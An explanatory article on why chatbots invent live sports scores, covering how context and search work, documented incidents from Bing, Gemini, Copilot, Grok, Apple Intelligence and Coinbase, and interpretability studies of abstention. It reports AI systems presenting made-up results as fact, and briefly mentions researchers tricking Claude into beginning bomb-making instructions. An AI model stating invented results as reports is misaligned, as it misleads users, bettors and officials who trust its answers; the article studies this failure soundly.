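# Why chatbots invent live sports results, and how to test for it

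## What does a chatbot have to work with when it is asked for a live score?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict which word comes next. They can explain the offside rule or name a past champion. Sometimes they also give a final score for a match that is still in progress or has not started, including who scored and when. This is commonly called "hallucination", though many researchers prefer "confabulation", meaning a fluent, specific answer that the model gives without having the information in it.

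Suppose Northport are at home to Eastvale (both clubs are made up). The match kicked off at eight. At twenty past nine, with about an hour played and Northport leading 2–1, a user asks a chatbot, "Who won tonight's game?" Nobody has won yet, and the question leaves out the date, the sport and the teams, which a friend watching with the user would already know.

The harness, which is the software around the model, combines the user's question with other text to form the context. The context contains the developer's hidden instructions, descriptions of any tools, the conversation so far and, last, the question. The model reads the context and starts to write.

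### Weights and context

It writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the harness picks one and adds it to the end of the text, and the model runs again on the slightly longer text. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, describes this loop for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with roughly 152,000 tokens to pick from. The probability of a whole answer $y_1, \dots, y_n$ is

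$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_t \mid c,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

where $c$ is the context and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusted and that stay fixed while the model answers. There is no term for the match. If Eastvale equalise, nothing on the right-hand side changes until somebody, or some piece of software, puts text about the goal into $c$.

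A model's weights store facts less reliably than an archive does. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 153 obscure questions whose answers were probably in its training data, and it failed about two-thirds of them. Asked a typical question, who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards ceremony (Rod Steiger), the model confidently named someone else. Kazei also wrote 26 sports questions but left them out of the main analysis because the model got none right. Qwen3-1.7B is tiny next to a commercial chatbot, so these rates shouldn't be applied to commercial chatbots, but they do show that a model can fail to recall a fact that was in its training data.

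Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives the cutoff as January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7 and July 2025 for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Developers finish training a model before releasing it, so a match in progress falls after every chatbot's cutoff. Even a model that remembered all its training data could learn the score only from text it receives during the conversation.

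The cutoff is also less exact than a date suggests. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison noted that the hidden instructions for Claude 4.6 had included a statement that Donald Trump was the current president, because its answers would otherwise deny this. He attributes the error to the cutoff combined with what the model had learned about Trump's false claim to have won in 2020. But Anthropic says the training data for both 4.6 models runs to August 2025, seven months after the inauguration. Presumably the data included the newer fact, but the older material outweighed it.

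Those hidden instructions, usually called the system prompt, are the first place a chatbot can get newer information. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps put one at the start of every conversation, and an earlier version of that page gave the current date as an example of what the prompt supplies. The November 2026 text in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has a slot for the date and time and gives the end of May 2026 as the cutoff. Anthropic instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from that May would if talking to someone from today, to say that it often cannot know about later events, and to point the user to web search.

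The same prompt includes an example of a post-cutoff event that the model can report. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026, suspended access to them three days later because of US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Anthropic notes in the prompt that this notice is the model's only source for these events. Nobody adds the Northport score to the prompt, so the system prompt alone gives the model a basis for saying that the result is unavailable to it, but not for stating a score.

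### Tool calls and three set-ups

A tool call can get the score into the context. Developers train models to write a structured request instead of an answer when a question calls for a tool. The request gives the tool's name and input, such as a web search for "Northport Eastvale score". The harness recognises the request, pauses the model, runs the search and adds the results to the context. The model then continues writing from the longer text, without visiting a website itself.

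Retrieval means fetching outside text to base an answer on. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) presents it as one of the industry's main remedies for invented answers, since a model without the answer will otherwise guess. OpenAI's *Web search* (2025) describes ChatGPT's version as pulling the latest information directly into the conversation. More precisely, the search adds the information to $c$ and leaves $\theta$ unchanged.

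How much of this machinery a chatbot has depends on the set-up. The simplest set-up has no search. A user may have switched it off, or a developer may be calling the model directly through its API, the interface for other people's software. Anthropic's updates to the app's system prompt don't apply to the API, so unless the developer adds instructions, the context may contain little more than the question "Who won tonight's game?", without even today's date.

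Another set-up gives the model a search tool that it may or may not use. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024), listed up-to-date sports scores among the benefits and said that ChatGPT would choose when to search. OpenAI's current help page, *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, says that ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and that users can also start a search manually.

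ChatGPT typically rewrites the question before searching. In OpenAI's example, a request for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8 becomes "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", and ChatGPT may send more specific queries after seeing the first results. Our question is so short that ChatGPT has to fill in many of the details. It can use the user's approximate location and, if the user has turned memory on, saved facts such as a favourite team. If it picks the wrong match, the search can return the wrong score even when it works perfectly. OpenAI also warns that results can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and a later section covers how search fails.

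The best-equipped products use a score feed, which a league or data company updates during play. Google's *4 ways soccer fans can catch every moment of the tournament* (2026) announced, just before the men's World Cup, that the Gemini app could now reference live match information, including the latest scores. Leagues are building similar products. Sports AI Radar's *Leagues and events are turning their apps into an AI second commentator* (2026) lists the Premier League Companion and Ask NBA among apps that draw on official live and historical data. A chatbot can also have more than one source. ChatGPT has web search, and Popular Science reports that OpenAI has also signed up information providers for sports, weather and stocks.

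All of these look the same to the user, who types a question and gets a confident paragraph back. Citations help somewhat, but OpenAI says only that answers based on a search "may include" them, so an answer without citations may still have come from a search. Search can also become unavailable without the user changing a setting, because a plan has reached its usage limit or a workplace administrator has disabled it.

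The model named on the screen may not be the one that answers. Anthropic redirects some queries from its Fable models to Opus 5 for safety reasons unrelated to sport, and users can switch models during a conversation. OpenAI (2026) announced in its release notes of 9 September that ChatGPT's voice mode can use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra when a question needs a search. Users also can't look up the chatbot's full instructions. Anthropic publishes one version of its prompt, for some chats with search turned off, but doesn't publish the versions for chats with search on. Willison points out that the published text also omits the tool descriptions.

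You can't tell from "I asked Claude" or "I asked ChatGPT" what was in the context, because two people can ask the same app the same question on the same evening while using different set-ups.

### Four things that can come back

At twenty past nine, with Northport 2–1 up, an answer can go one of four ways.

| Outcome | Example answer | What the score rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and supported | "It isn't over yet. Northport lead 2–1 after about an hour." | A feed or web page in the context that carries the current score |
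| Abstention | "I can't see live scores, so I don't know. The league's site will have it." | No score given |
| Stale answer | "Northport are winning 1–0." | A page that was right at half-time |
| Fabricated result | "Northport won 3–1, with a late header from their captain." | Nothing in the training data or the context |

The word "supported" matters in the first row because a correct answer can still be fabricated. If a chatbot with no search answers "Northport are 2–1 up" and happens to be right, it has still invented the score. Lucky guesses will be common because football has only a handful of common scores and "who won?" has three possible answers. Anyone who checks only whether the answer was right will therefore credit the chatbot with information it never had. A model can also faithfully copy a mistake from a web page, in which case its answer is wrong but not fabricated.

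Abstention needs its own row because researchers have often grouped it with error. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 first authors of papers on hallucination. Of the 24, 23 thought the field should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 reported doing so in their own work. The distinction matters to someone waiting on a score, who would know to check the league's website after reading "I don't know" but would get no cue to check from "Northport won 3–1".

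Some answers fall in between, such as "I'm not certain, but I think it finished 3–1." Kim and colleagues would classify that as expressed uncertainty. By the definitions in the table, it is still a fabricated result, though a less harmful one, because the score has no source and the match hasn't finished. Counts of invented answers can differ just because they treat hedged answers differently.

### "Hallucination" or "confabulation"

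Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argued in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that choosing metaphors more carefully would help researchers and the public understand these systems, and used "hallucination" as their example. To hallucinate is to perceive something that isn't there, but a language model perceives nothing. *Confabulation* (2024) gives this as one reason to prefer the newer word "confabulation", which avoids suggesting that models have sensory experiences or even consciousness. The paper adds that the newer word is more considerate towards people with mental illness and makes it clearer that no malice is involved. It also acknowledges that both words come from psychiatry and make the machine sound like a person.

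The clinical meaning of confabulation fits the case of the live score rather well. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* describes confabulations as false memories that fill gaps in memory, with no intention to deceive, most often in people with dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome. Clinicians use the term "provoked confabulation" when someone makes up an answer to a question they can't answer, as a chatbot does when it invents a reply to "Who won tonight's game?" *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) used provoked confabulation to collect made-up answers from human volunteers.

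Researchers disagree on exactly what counts as a confabulation. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines it as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Its example is a model that names the right target of a cancer drug on one run and the wrong one on the next. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* similarly expects confabulated answers to contradict one another when the same question is repeated.

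Kim and colleagues define confabulation in almost the opposite way, as a confident error that no change to the wording, instructions or sampling settings corrects. This suggests that the model lacks the knowledge or can't access it. They give events after the knowledge cutoff as a particularly clear case. If some variant does produce the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion" and infer that the model has the knowledge. The drug example would presumably be a semantic illusion.

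Their test makes good sense for drug targets but much less for football. Kim and colleagues recommend rewording the question about ten times. If a model with no information about a match guessed at random each time between a home win, an away win and a draw, at least one of ten guesses would be right about 98 per cent of the time, and the test would wrongly count the model as having that information. Real models repeat their guesses far more often, so the true figure is lower, but the problem remains for any question with few possible answers. The plainer definition, an answer produced without the information it states, does not depend on whether a guess happens to be right.

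### Reports and forecasts

A chatbot can properly discuss a match that hasn't been played yet, as long as it is forecasting. During the 2026 World Cup, OpenAI began showing odds in ChatGPT's search results from Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade on the outcome of events. *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes real-time match odds labelled "Source: Kalshi". On the day of the semi-final between France and Spain, ChatGPT showed France with a 60 per cent chance of winning, according to *"أوبن إيه آي" تدخل سوق تنبؤات كأس العالم* in the newspaper Al-Araby Al-Jadeed (2026).

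A figure like that shows how likely traders thought a French win was, so a Spanish win would not make it false, but the scoreboard can refute a report of the result. The two can be worded very similarly. "France to win 2–1" is a prediction, while "France won 2–1", written before kick-off, is a fabricated result. Products also put them side by side; OpenAI's *The World Cup on ChatGPT*, for example, offers results, predictions and post-match recaps in a single list.

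In the Northport match, a chatbot that says "the market had Northport as 60 per cent favourites before kick-off, but I can't see the score" gives a forecast and abstains from reporting a result. If it concludes from the same odds that "Northport won", it has invented a result.

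## What happened when AI systems reported games they could not see?

In February 2023 Microsoft released a preview of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built in. Unlike ChatGPT at the time, the chatbot could search the web, and its news summaries had footnotes linking to the sources. On 8 February the Associated Press asked it for the most important sports event of the past 24 hours. The agency expected an answer about LeBron James, who had broken basketball's career scoring record the night before.

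Bing's answer was about the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season, which was still four days away. O'Brien (2023) reports in *The AP asked Bing about sports news on LeBron's big day* that the answer gave a 31–28 win for the Philadelphia Eagles over the Kansas City Chiefs, the lengths of throws and field goals, and the names of three songs from Rihanna's half-time show. The teams, quarterbacks and singer were correct, and were public knowledge before the game. Bing had made up the rest, and the Chiefs won 38–35. O'Brien quotes Microsoft executives on their plans for Bing, but nobody at the company on this answer.

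A leading question can't explain the mistake, because the agency hadn't mentioned football.

### The next Super Bowl

The Chiefs were in the Super Bowl again a year later, against the San Francisco 49ers on 11 February 2024. The technology site TechCrunch reported that before the game started, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were both describing it as over. According to a copy of TechCrunch's text on the blog Hudai Technology (2024), Gemini leaned towards the Chiefs and credited their quarterback, Patrick Mahomes, with 286 yards of running, which would be a decent total for passing but is absurdly high for running. Copilot reported a 49ers win and attached incorrect citations. MSPoweruser's *Gemini revealed the score of the Super Bowl before the game* gives Copilot's score as 24–21.

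The screenshot that spread furthest came from Reddit. According to the technology site Hypertext, a user had asked Gemini only for the betting odds. Gemini stated the current date correctly but said the game had taken place the day before and that the 49ers had won 34–28. So Gemini was giving different winners to different people. The Chiefs won the real game 25–22 in overtime.

Neither Hypertext nor MSPoweruser quotes a response from Google or Microsoft. Geo News (2024) suggested on 12 February that the problem might already have gone away.

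ChatGPT did better than the coverage implies. Hypertext's opening summary lists it among the chatbots that "served up the wrong answers", but the article itself says TechCrunch got no answer from ChatGPT. The game had already finished, so an answer would have been useful, but ChatGPT at least did not invent one.

### Summaries and alerts that nobody asked for

In the next cases, the AI system wrote about a game without a user asking about it. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also writes short summaries of what people are discussing on X (formerly Twitter). In July 2024, the US men's basketball team and Serbia were tied 28–28 after the first quarter of an Olympic warm-up game. Grok's summary gave that as the final score, but the US went on to win 105–79.

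Andrew Bucholtz, who covered the mistake for the sports-media site Awful Announcing, thought it fairly harmless because most readers would realise that the score was absurdly low. It was also a draw, which basketball teams settle in overtime. The score had been correct for a moment during the game, but Grok reported it as final. A later section explains how search results can lead a chatbot to report a partial score as a final one.

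Apple had a similar problem in January 2025 with Apple Intelligence, which combines an iPhone's waiting notifications into one summary. The darts player Luke Littler won his world championship semi-final on a Thursday night, and the BBC News app sent out the story. On Friday, hours before the final, some users saw a summary saying that Littler had won the championship. BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* traces the error to the semi-final story and notes that the summary's other two items, on South Korea and flu, were accurate.

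The same software also showed some users of the separate BBC Sport app a summary that day that correctly had Littler facing Michael van Gerwen in the final, but also made a false claim about the tennis player Rafael Nadal. Littler beat van Gerwen 7–3 that evening, and The Irish Times' *Luke Littler claims back-to-back PDC World Championship titles* (2026) reports that he won the title again a year later.

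The BBC had already complained to Apple about an earlier false headline. After the January alerts, Apple promised an update that would "further clarify" when a notification was a summary written by its software, according to the Irish Examiner's *Apple says it will update AI feature after inaccurate news alerts*. The summaries already carried an icon. A clearer label tells readers where a summary came from, but the summary can still be false.

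Grok's next mistake was more elaborate. On 2 October 2025, the 49ers were playing the Los Angeles Rams, and the score was 20–7 in the third quarter when Grok published a summary reporting that the 49ers had won 28–24. Drew Lerner, also of Awful Announcing, reproduces the summary, in which 49ers running back Christian McCaffrey scored twice, including the decisive touchdown in the fourth quarter, and the Rams failed in a late attempt to keep the ball.

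Grok had also updated the season records, moving the 49ers to four wins and one defeat and the Rams to three and two. The 49ers did win, but 26–23 in overtime. The story carried a notice at the bottom that it summarised posts on X, might change and could contain mistakes. Neither Lerner nor Bucholtz reports a comment from the company.

On 20 December 2025, hours before the Eagles played the Washington Commanders, the Google app showed some users an AI-written post saying the Eagles had won 27–17 and taken their division. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google app hiccup jumps the gun before the Eagles-Commanders game* describes the invented highlights, including more than 200 passing yards for quarterback Jalen Hurts and a key touchdown by Saquon Barkley. The Eagles won the real game 29–18. The post included a small warning that AI can make mistakes. The article contains no response from Google.

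The post linked to an accurate preview in which a local television station said the Eagles *could* win the division for a second year running. Subodha Kumar, a professor at Temple University, told the newspaper that such links make false information look legitimate. But anyone who opened this link would have seen the error. One fan wrote on Reddit that the post had made them wonder whether they'd missed a game.

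### The West Ham match that never took place

In autumn 2025 West Midlands Police had to assess the risks of a football match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv, and advise a Safety Advisory Group convened by the city council. On 16 October the group decided that Maccabi's fans could not attend the match, which was due on 6 November. The decision caused a national row, and the government pressed for other options. When the group met again on 24 October, the police supplied a longer document, dated 23 October.

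One passage in it described a match between Maccabi and West Ham in the Europa Conference League on 9 November 2023, calling it Maccabi's "last competitive appearance on UK soil to date". PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament* gives the wording as Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, quoted it in Parliament. The two clubs have never played each other, and West Ham beat Olympiakos of Greece 1–0 that day. The Maccabi match was invented, but the quoted passage gives no score for it.

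It took the police three attempts to explain where the match had come from. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) sets them out:

- On 1 December 2025 the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the committee that the reference came from "social media scraping". He denied that it came from an AI search.
- On 6 January 2026 he said that the force did not use AI and that the match had turned up in a Google search.
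- On 12 January he wrote to apologise. The match had come from Microsoft Copilot.

Guildford wrote that he had learned this only on the previous Friday, while the force was preparing its response to an official inspection. The committee accepted that nobody had told him before the January hearing. It also found that other people in the force knew by then, and criticised him for not looking into the question after MPs first raised it. Evidence from the force suggested that whoever used Copilot did so without authorisation.

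The invented West Ham match could not have caused the ban, because the group had imposed it a week before the police wrote the document. News reports often give the match as the reason anyway. The headline of Gizmodo's *British Police Used Microsoft Copilot for Faulty Report* presents the ban as a result of the faulty report, and PC Gamer's article opens by saying Guildford admitted that the decision itself resulted from Copilot. In the letter PC Gamer quotes, Guildford admits only that the West Ham reference came from Copilot.

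But AI did play some part before the ban. On 10 October the officer in charge of the operation wrote to the group about violence around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam the year before. The Home Affairs Committee calls some of the information in the letter questionable and understands that part of it came from an AI search.

Microsoft told Gizmodo that it had asked the police for more information and had been unable to reproduce the error. The company added that Copilot combines several web sources into one response, links to them and encourages users to check them.

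I wouldn't read much into the failed reproduction.

The Home Affairs Committee's account includes neither the officer's question nor Copilot's full reply, so Microsoft may not have known what to type. Copilot would have had to supply the opponent if the officer asked when Maccabi last played in Britain, but not if he asked about "the West Ham match". By January 2026, the web had also gained plenty of articles pointing out that the match never happened, and Copilot could draw on them.

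Copilot might also have copied the match from a faulty web page instead of inventing it, though none of these accounts mentions such a page.

### Norway 3, Brazil 2

On 5 July 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase notified customers that Norway had beaten Brazil 3–2 at the World Cup, although the match had not started. Protos' *Coinbase AI push notification hallucinated World Cup winner* reports that the AI software also made up commentary naming Erling Haaland as a goalscorer.

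The accounts agree that the alert came before play started, but disagree about how early. FIFA's *Post Match Summary Report* (2026) lists a 16:00 kick-off, and NDTV (2026) reports that severe weather delayed it. One customer posted that the match was still five hours away. But PYMNTS's *An AI Told Millions Norway Won. The Match Hadn’t Started* (2026) reports that Coinbase's market page was showing a weather delay at the time, which suggests the alert came much closer to kick-off. Customers may have seen the alert at different times.

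When the teams did play, nobody scored for 79 minutes. The match summary in the Associated Press's *Norway 2, Brazil 1* (2026) lists goals by Haaland in the 80th and 90th minutes and a Neymar penalty for Brazil ten minutes into stoppage time.

PYMNTS, citing the news site CoinDesk, reports that the alert came from Trends, a feature that puts AI-written news next to market prices in Coinbase's prediction-market app. According to Protos, the notifications draw on data from Kalshi, the prediction market whose odds also appear in ChatGPT, and sometimes present a sharp price movement as news. If that happened here, a forecast was reported as a result. That would explain only part of the error, because a price on Norway to win contains neither a 3–2 scoreline nor a goalscorer.

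Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, responded to complaints by saying he was looking into it with the team. The next day Max Branzburg, its head of consumer products, posted that the company had fixed the story and made updates to avoid similar errors, but he didn't describe the updates. He also joked that "maybe the AI knew something we didn't", because Norway had won and Haaland had scored twice.

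A more ordinary explanation is that a knockout match has two possible winners and Haaland, Norway's leading scorer, was the obvious name to pick. Protos makes the same point. The joke also leaves out the customers who had bet on the match and had just read that it was over.

It isn't clear how many people received the alert. PYMNTS says "millions of users", citing the technology site CNET. NDTV quotes a complaint that uses a similar phrase, apparently about Coinbase's customers in general. Neither article gives a figure from Coinbase for the number of recipients.

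### The cases by state of play and product

The table groups the cases by what was happening in the game when the claim appeared. "Feed summary" covers Grok's trend summaries and the post in the Google app.

| State of the game | System and date | Product | Claim | Real result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not started | Bing, February 2023 | Chat answer | Eagles beat Chiefs 31–28 | Chiefs won 38–35 |
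| Not started | Gemini, February 2024 | Chat answer | 49ers beat Chiefs 34–28 | Chiefs won 25–22 |
| Not started | Copilot, February 2024 | Chat answer | 49ers beat Chiefs 24–21 | Chiefs won 25–22 |
| Not started | Apple Intelligence, January 2025 | Push alert | Littler won the title | Littler won 7–3 |
| Not started | Google app, December 2025 | Feed summary | Eagles beat Commanders 27–17 | Eagles won 29–18 |
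| Not started | Coinbase, July 2026 | Push alert | Norway beat Brazil 3–2 | Norway won 2–1 |
| In progress | Grok, July 2024 | Feed summary | USA and Serbia finished 28–28 | USA won 105–79 |
| In progress | Grok, October 2025 | Feed summary | 49ers beat Rams 28–24 | 49ers won 26–23 |
| Never scheduled | Copilot, October 2025 | Chat answer, copied into a police document | West Ham played Maccabi Tel Aviv | No match |

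The table doesn't include finished games, though chatbots invent details about those too. In Sanity Unleashed's *It's embarrassingly easy to catch AI systems telling lies* (2026), Gemini's description of a golf shot from the previous day's Masters doesn't match what the user had watched.

Games that hadn't started make up most of the list, probably in part because those errors are the easiest to catch. Anyone who knows the kick-off time can see that a final score is false. The user had to have seen the round to catch the error about the golf shot. The police and the Safety Advisory Group both missed the error about the West Ham match, and the group's members would have had to look up a fixture from two years earlier to catch it.

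Four of the claims had the right winner: Littler, the Eagles in 2025, Norway, and the 49ers against the Rams. None of the claimed final scores was right. If the Google app's post had appeared after the game and happened to give the correct score, probably nobody would have taken a screenshot.

Readers can do much less about an error in an alert on a locked phone than about one in a chatbot's answer. A chatbot user can ask for a source or rephrase the question, but someone reading an alert may not know that AI wrote it. The BBC complained that Apple's summaries looked as if they came directly from the BBC.

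Many of these systems also had relevant text or data. Apple's software had a story about the semi-final, Grok had posts from people watching, and the Google app's post linked to a preview. Each source described an earlier stage of events, and the software supplied an ending when it could have left the result open.

### Screenshots, press tests and the missing rate

A genuine screenshot shows that a product gave an answer at least once. It usually leaves out the earlier conversation, the settings and the model version, and people can edit or crop it. A press test is better evidence because the reporter knows what they asked and when. But the Associated Press published a single answer from Bing, which made news because it was wrong, while a correct answer, such as LeBron James's record, would have left little to report.

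Neither kind of evidence gives a rate. Suppose $n$ people ask a chatbot about a game that hasn't started, a fraction $p$ of them get an invented result, and a fraction $s$ of those people post it. Then

$$\text{number of posts} \approx n \times p \times s$$

and the public sees only the number of posts. With one in ten affected users posting, ten screenshots could come from a thousand people and a failure rate of 10 per cent. They could equally come from a million people and a failure rate of 0.01 per cent. To tell these apart, someone would have to count the correct answers and the abstentions as well, and hardly anyone posts those.

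The same problem affects Kumar's remark to The Philadelphia Inquirer that these errors are most common around big sporting events. He may be right, but the article gives no counts. More people ask about the Super Bowl than about an ordinary league game, so it would produce more screenshots of errors even if chatbots failed equally often on both.

Incident databases don't solve this either. The OECD's *Coinbase AI System Sends False World Cup Result Notification* classifies the Norway alert as an AI incident. The entry is itself AI-generated and links to press articles. Counting such entries would measure press coverage at least as much as errors.

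Details also change as a story spreads. NESN (2024), a New England sports broadcaster, attributed the 34–28 Super Bowl answer to ChatGPT, but Hypertext and MSPoweruser attributed it to Gemini. The original post was in the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, which may explain the mix-up. A caption in the Irish Examiner says the Littler alert arrived before the competition began, though only the final remained when it was sent. PC Gamer dates the ban on Maccabi's fans to November, but the Home Affairs Committee dates it to 16 October. Someone who collected these cases from retellings could easily blame the wrong company or count one incident twice.

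The early cases are chat answers, and most of the later ones are summaries or alerts. Chatbots may well have improved at reporting scores, but journalists may also have lost interest in chatbots getting them wrong, while still reporting false alerts sent to thousands of phones.

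## Why does the model invent a score instead of saying it cannot see the game?

Match reports usually give the winner first, then the score, then who scored and when, and perhaps the league standings. Reporters write them after the game, so a sentence that begins "Northport won" nearly always comes from someone who knew the result. A language model trained on many such reports learns how that sentence usually continues, and it can continue it just as fluently when it has no access to the result.

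### An invented report, token by token

At twenty past nine, with Northport leading 2–1, someone asks a chatbot that can't search the web, "Who won, Northport or Eastvale?" Suppose Northport are a famous club and usually win at home. The made-up percentages below show how the chatbot could come to answer, "Northport won 3–1, with a late header from their captain."

| Text so far | Likely next tokens | What limits the choice |
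|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | "Northport" 55%, "Eastvale" 20%, "I" 15% | "I" would open "I can't see live scores" |
| Northport | "won" 80%, "drew" 10%, "lost" 5% | Reports usually name the winner first |
| Northport won | "2" 45%, "1" 25%, "3" 20% | A winning team must have scored |
| Northport won 3– | "1" 45%, "0" 35%, "2" 15% | The losers must have fewer than three |
| Northport won 3–1, with a late header from | "their" 40%, the main striker's name 30% | The scorer should play for Northport |

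Every row has a sensible next token even though the context contains nothing about the game, so the model never reaches a point where it has no plausible score to write.

The model favours Northport because Northport won most of the games in its training data, and it favours low scores because they are common in football. Once the answer reads "Northport won", a score of 3–1 has a 9 per cent chance (0.20 × 0.45). If "1" follows "2–" 55 per cent of the time, 2–1 has a chance of about 25 per cent. A harness that always picked the most likely token would report 2–1 every time. Chatbots usually pick tokens with some randomness, so two users can get different scores or different winners, as Gemini's users did before the 2024 Super Bowl.

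Each choice also narrows the later ones. After a 3–1 win for Northport, the report should describe four goals and credit three of them to Northport. When Grok invented a win for the 49ers, it also changed both teams' season records to match.

Extra detail makes a report more convincing but less likely to be true. Even if the model's percentages matched real football exactly, and the captain headed a late goal in one in ten 3–1 wins, a report of a 3–1 win with a late header from the captain would be right less than 1 per cent of the time.

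One of the sports questions that Kazei left out of the main analysis asked who won the 2023 World Series, baseball's championship. Qwen3-1.7B answered that the Los Angeles Dodgers had beaten the Chicago Cubs in seven games. The Texas Rangers won, and the Dodgers and Cubs could not have met in the final because both play in the National League, whose champion faces the American League's. The answer was false but looked like a real result, with two famous teams and a realistic series length, and the model gave the answer's tokens an average probability of about 91 per cent.

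Once a model has started writing a match report, it may have trouble switching to saying that it cannot see the game. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers tricked Claude 3.5 Haiku into starting to write bomb-making instructions. Claude refused only after finishing a grammatical sentence, and the researchers traced the delay partly to internal features that favour correct grammar and consistency. This evidence is only suggestive for match reports, but if they work the same way, a model that has written "Northport won" will probably supply a score before it reaches a point where it could say that it has none.

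### What a familiar name does to "I don't know"

A lot therefore depends on whether the answer opens with "Northport" or with "I". In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found part of what determines this in Google's small Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and excluded the rest.

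They then used a sparse autoencoder to examine the model's internal state at the last token of each name. A sparse autoencoder breaks that state down into many separate patterns, called features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature was active almost only on known names, such as LeBron James, and another almost only on unknown names, such as Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The misspelling "Michael Joordan" also activated the unknown-name feature.

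The researchers could turn these features up and down. On 100 questions about unknown names, turning up the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B abstain almost every time, and removing that feature's direction from the weights made it abstain much less. Turning up the unknown-name feature could also make the model decline to answer about a famous basketball player. Turning up the known-name feature reduced abstentions only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss without the adjustment. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

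Anthropic reports a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a circuit leads the model to say it has too little information, and a known-name feature switches that circuit off. Claude therefore answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, Claude quite consistently said that Batkin plays chess. The circuit can also be wrongly switched off without intervention, when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

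A famous club's name might cause this misfire too. The known-name feature tracks whether the model has facts about the club, and the model has many, but it lacks the live score the user wants. This is an inference, because neither group tested a live match.

Word order could make this worse. In these models, the state at each token depends only on that token and the text before it. In "Did Northport win tonight?", the model processes "Northport" before "tonight", so the feature should respond to the famous name the same way whether the question is about tonight or 1998. The model can still combine the name and the date at later tokens, so a misfire isn't certain.

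Ferrando and colleagues also checked the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff. As they had predicted, the unknown-name feature was active more often on these titles and the known-name feature less often. But a new song usually has a new title. A question about tonight's match names two clubs that were already in the training data, so the unknown-name feature may not activate.

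Some evidence also counts against the inference. Qwen3-1.7B abstained when Kazei asked which Taylor Swift album came out on 19 April 2024, and when asked about a 2025 film by Bong Joon-ho. So a famous name doesn't always stop the model from abstaining, at least when the question also includes a recent date. A name in the question also can't explain every invention, because the Associated Press named no team when it asked Bing about the past day's sport.

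### An early push to answer and a late correction

Models often contain some sign that they should abstain and answer anyway. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Just before the first token of the answer, they compared the model's highest score for a token that starts an answer, $z_{c^*}$, with its highest score for one that starts an abstention, $z_{a^*}$:

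$$\Delta = z_{c^*} - z_{a^*}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the model leans towards answering. The difference between two tokens' scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so in the made-up Northport example, with "Northport" at 55 per cent and "I" at 15, $\Delta$ is $\ln(0.55/0.15)$, or about 1.3. The sign of $\Delta$ matched what the models went on to do in 97.6 per cent of cases, so the choice is nearly always made by the time the first token appears.

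The researchers used questions with no definite answer, questions about passages that lacked the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed. None was about live sport, though a passage without the answer is a bit like a web search that doesn't return the score. When an answerable question was compared with an unanswerable one, $\Delta$ was lower for the unanswerable question about 81 per cent of the time on average. But the models still leaned towards answering 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 per cent for the best model to 41 per cent for the worst.

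Nguyen and colleagues traced $\Delta$ to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5 per cent. The components that favour answering act in the earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the lead that answering has by then.

Strengthening the late components doesn't stop the model from answering when it should abstain. Multiplying the output of the abstaining components by as much as a thousand barely reduced wrongful answers, although multiplying the output of the answering components by ten almost eliminated wrongful abstentions.

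### ConfabQA, a test of when small models abstain

Tests of this kind often draw all their easy questions from older facts and all their hard ones from recent events, so nobody can tell whether a model abstains because it lacks the fact or because the question mentions a recent year. Kazei built ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema, to separate these two causes, which is why it includes the obscure older questions described earlier.

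Qwen3-1.7B's answers came out as follows.

| Questions | Number | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, before the cutoff | 143 | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 153 | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the cutoff | 488 | 95 | 147 | 246 |
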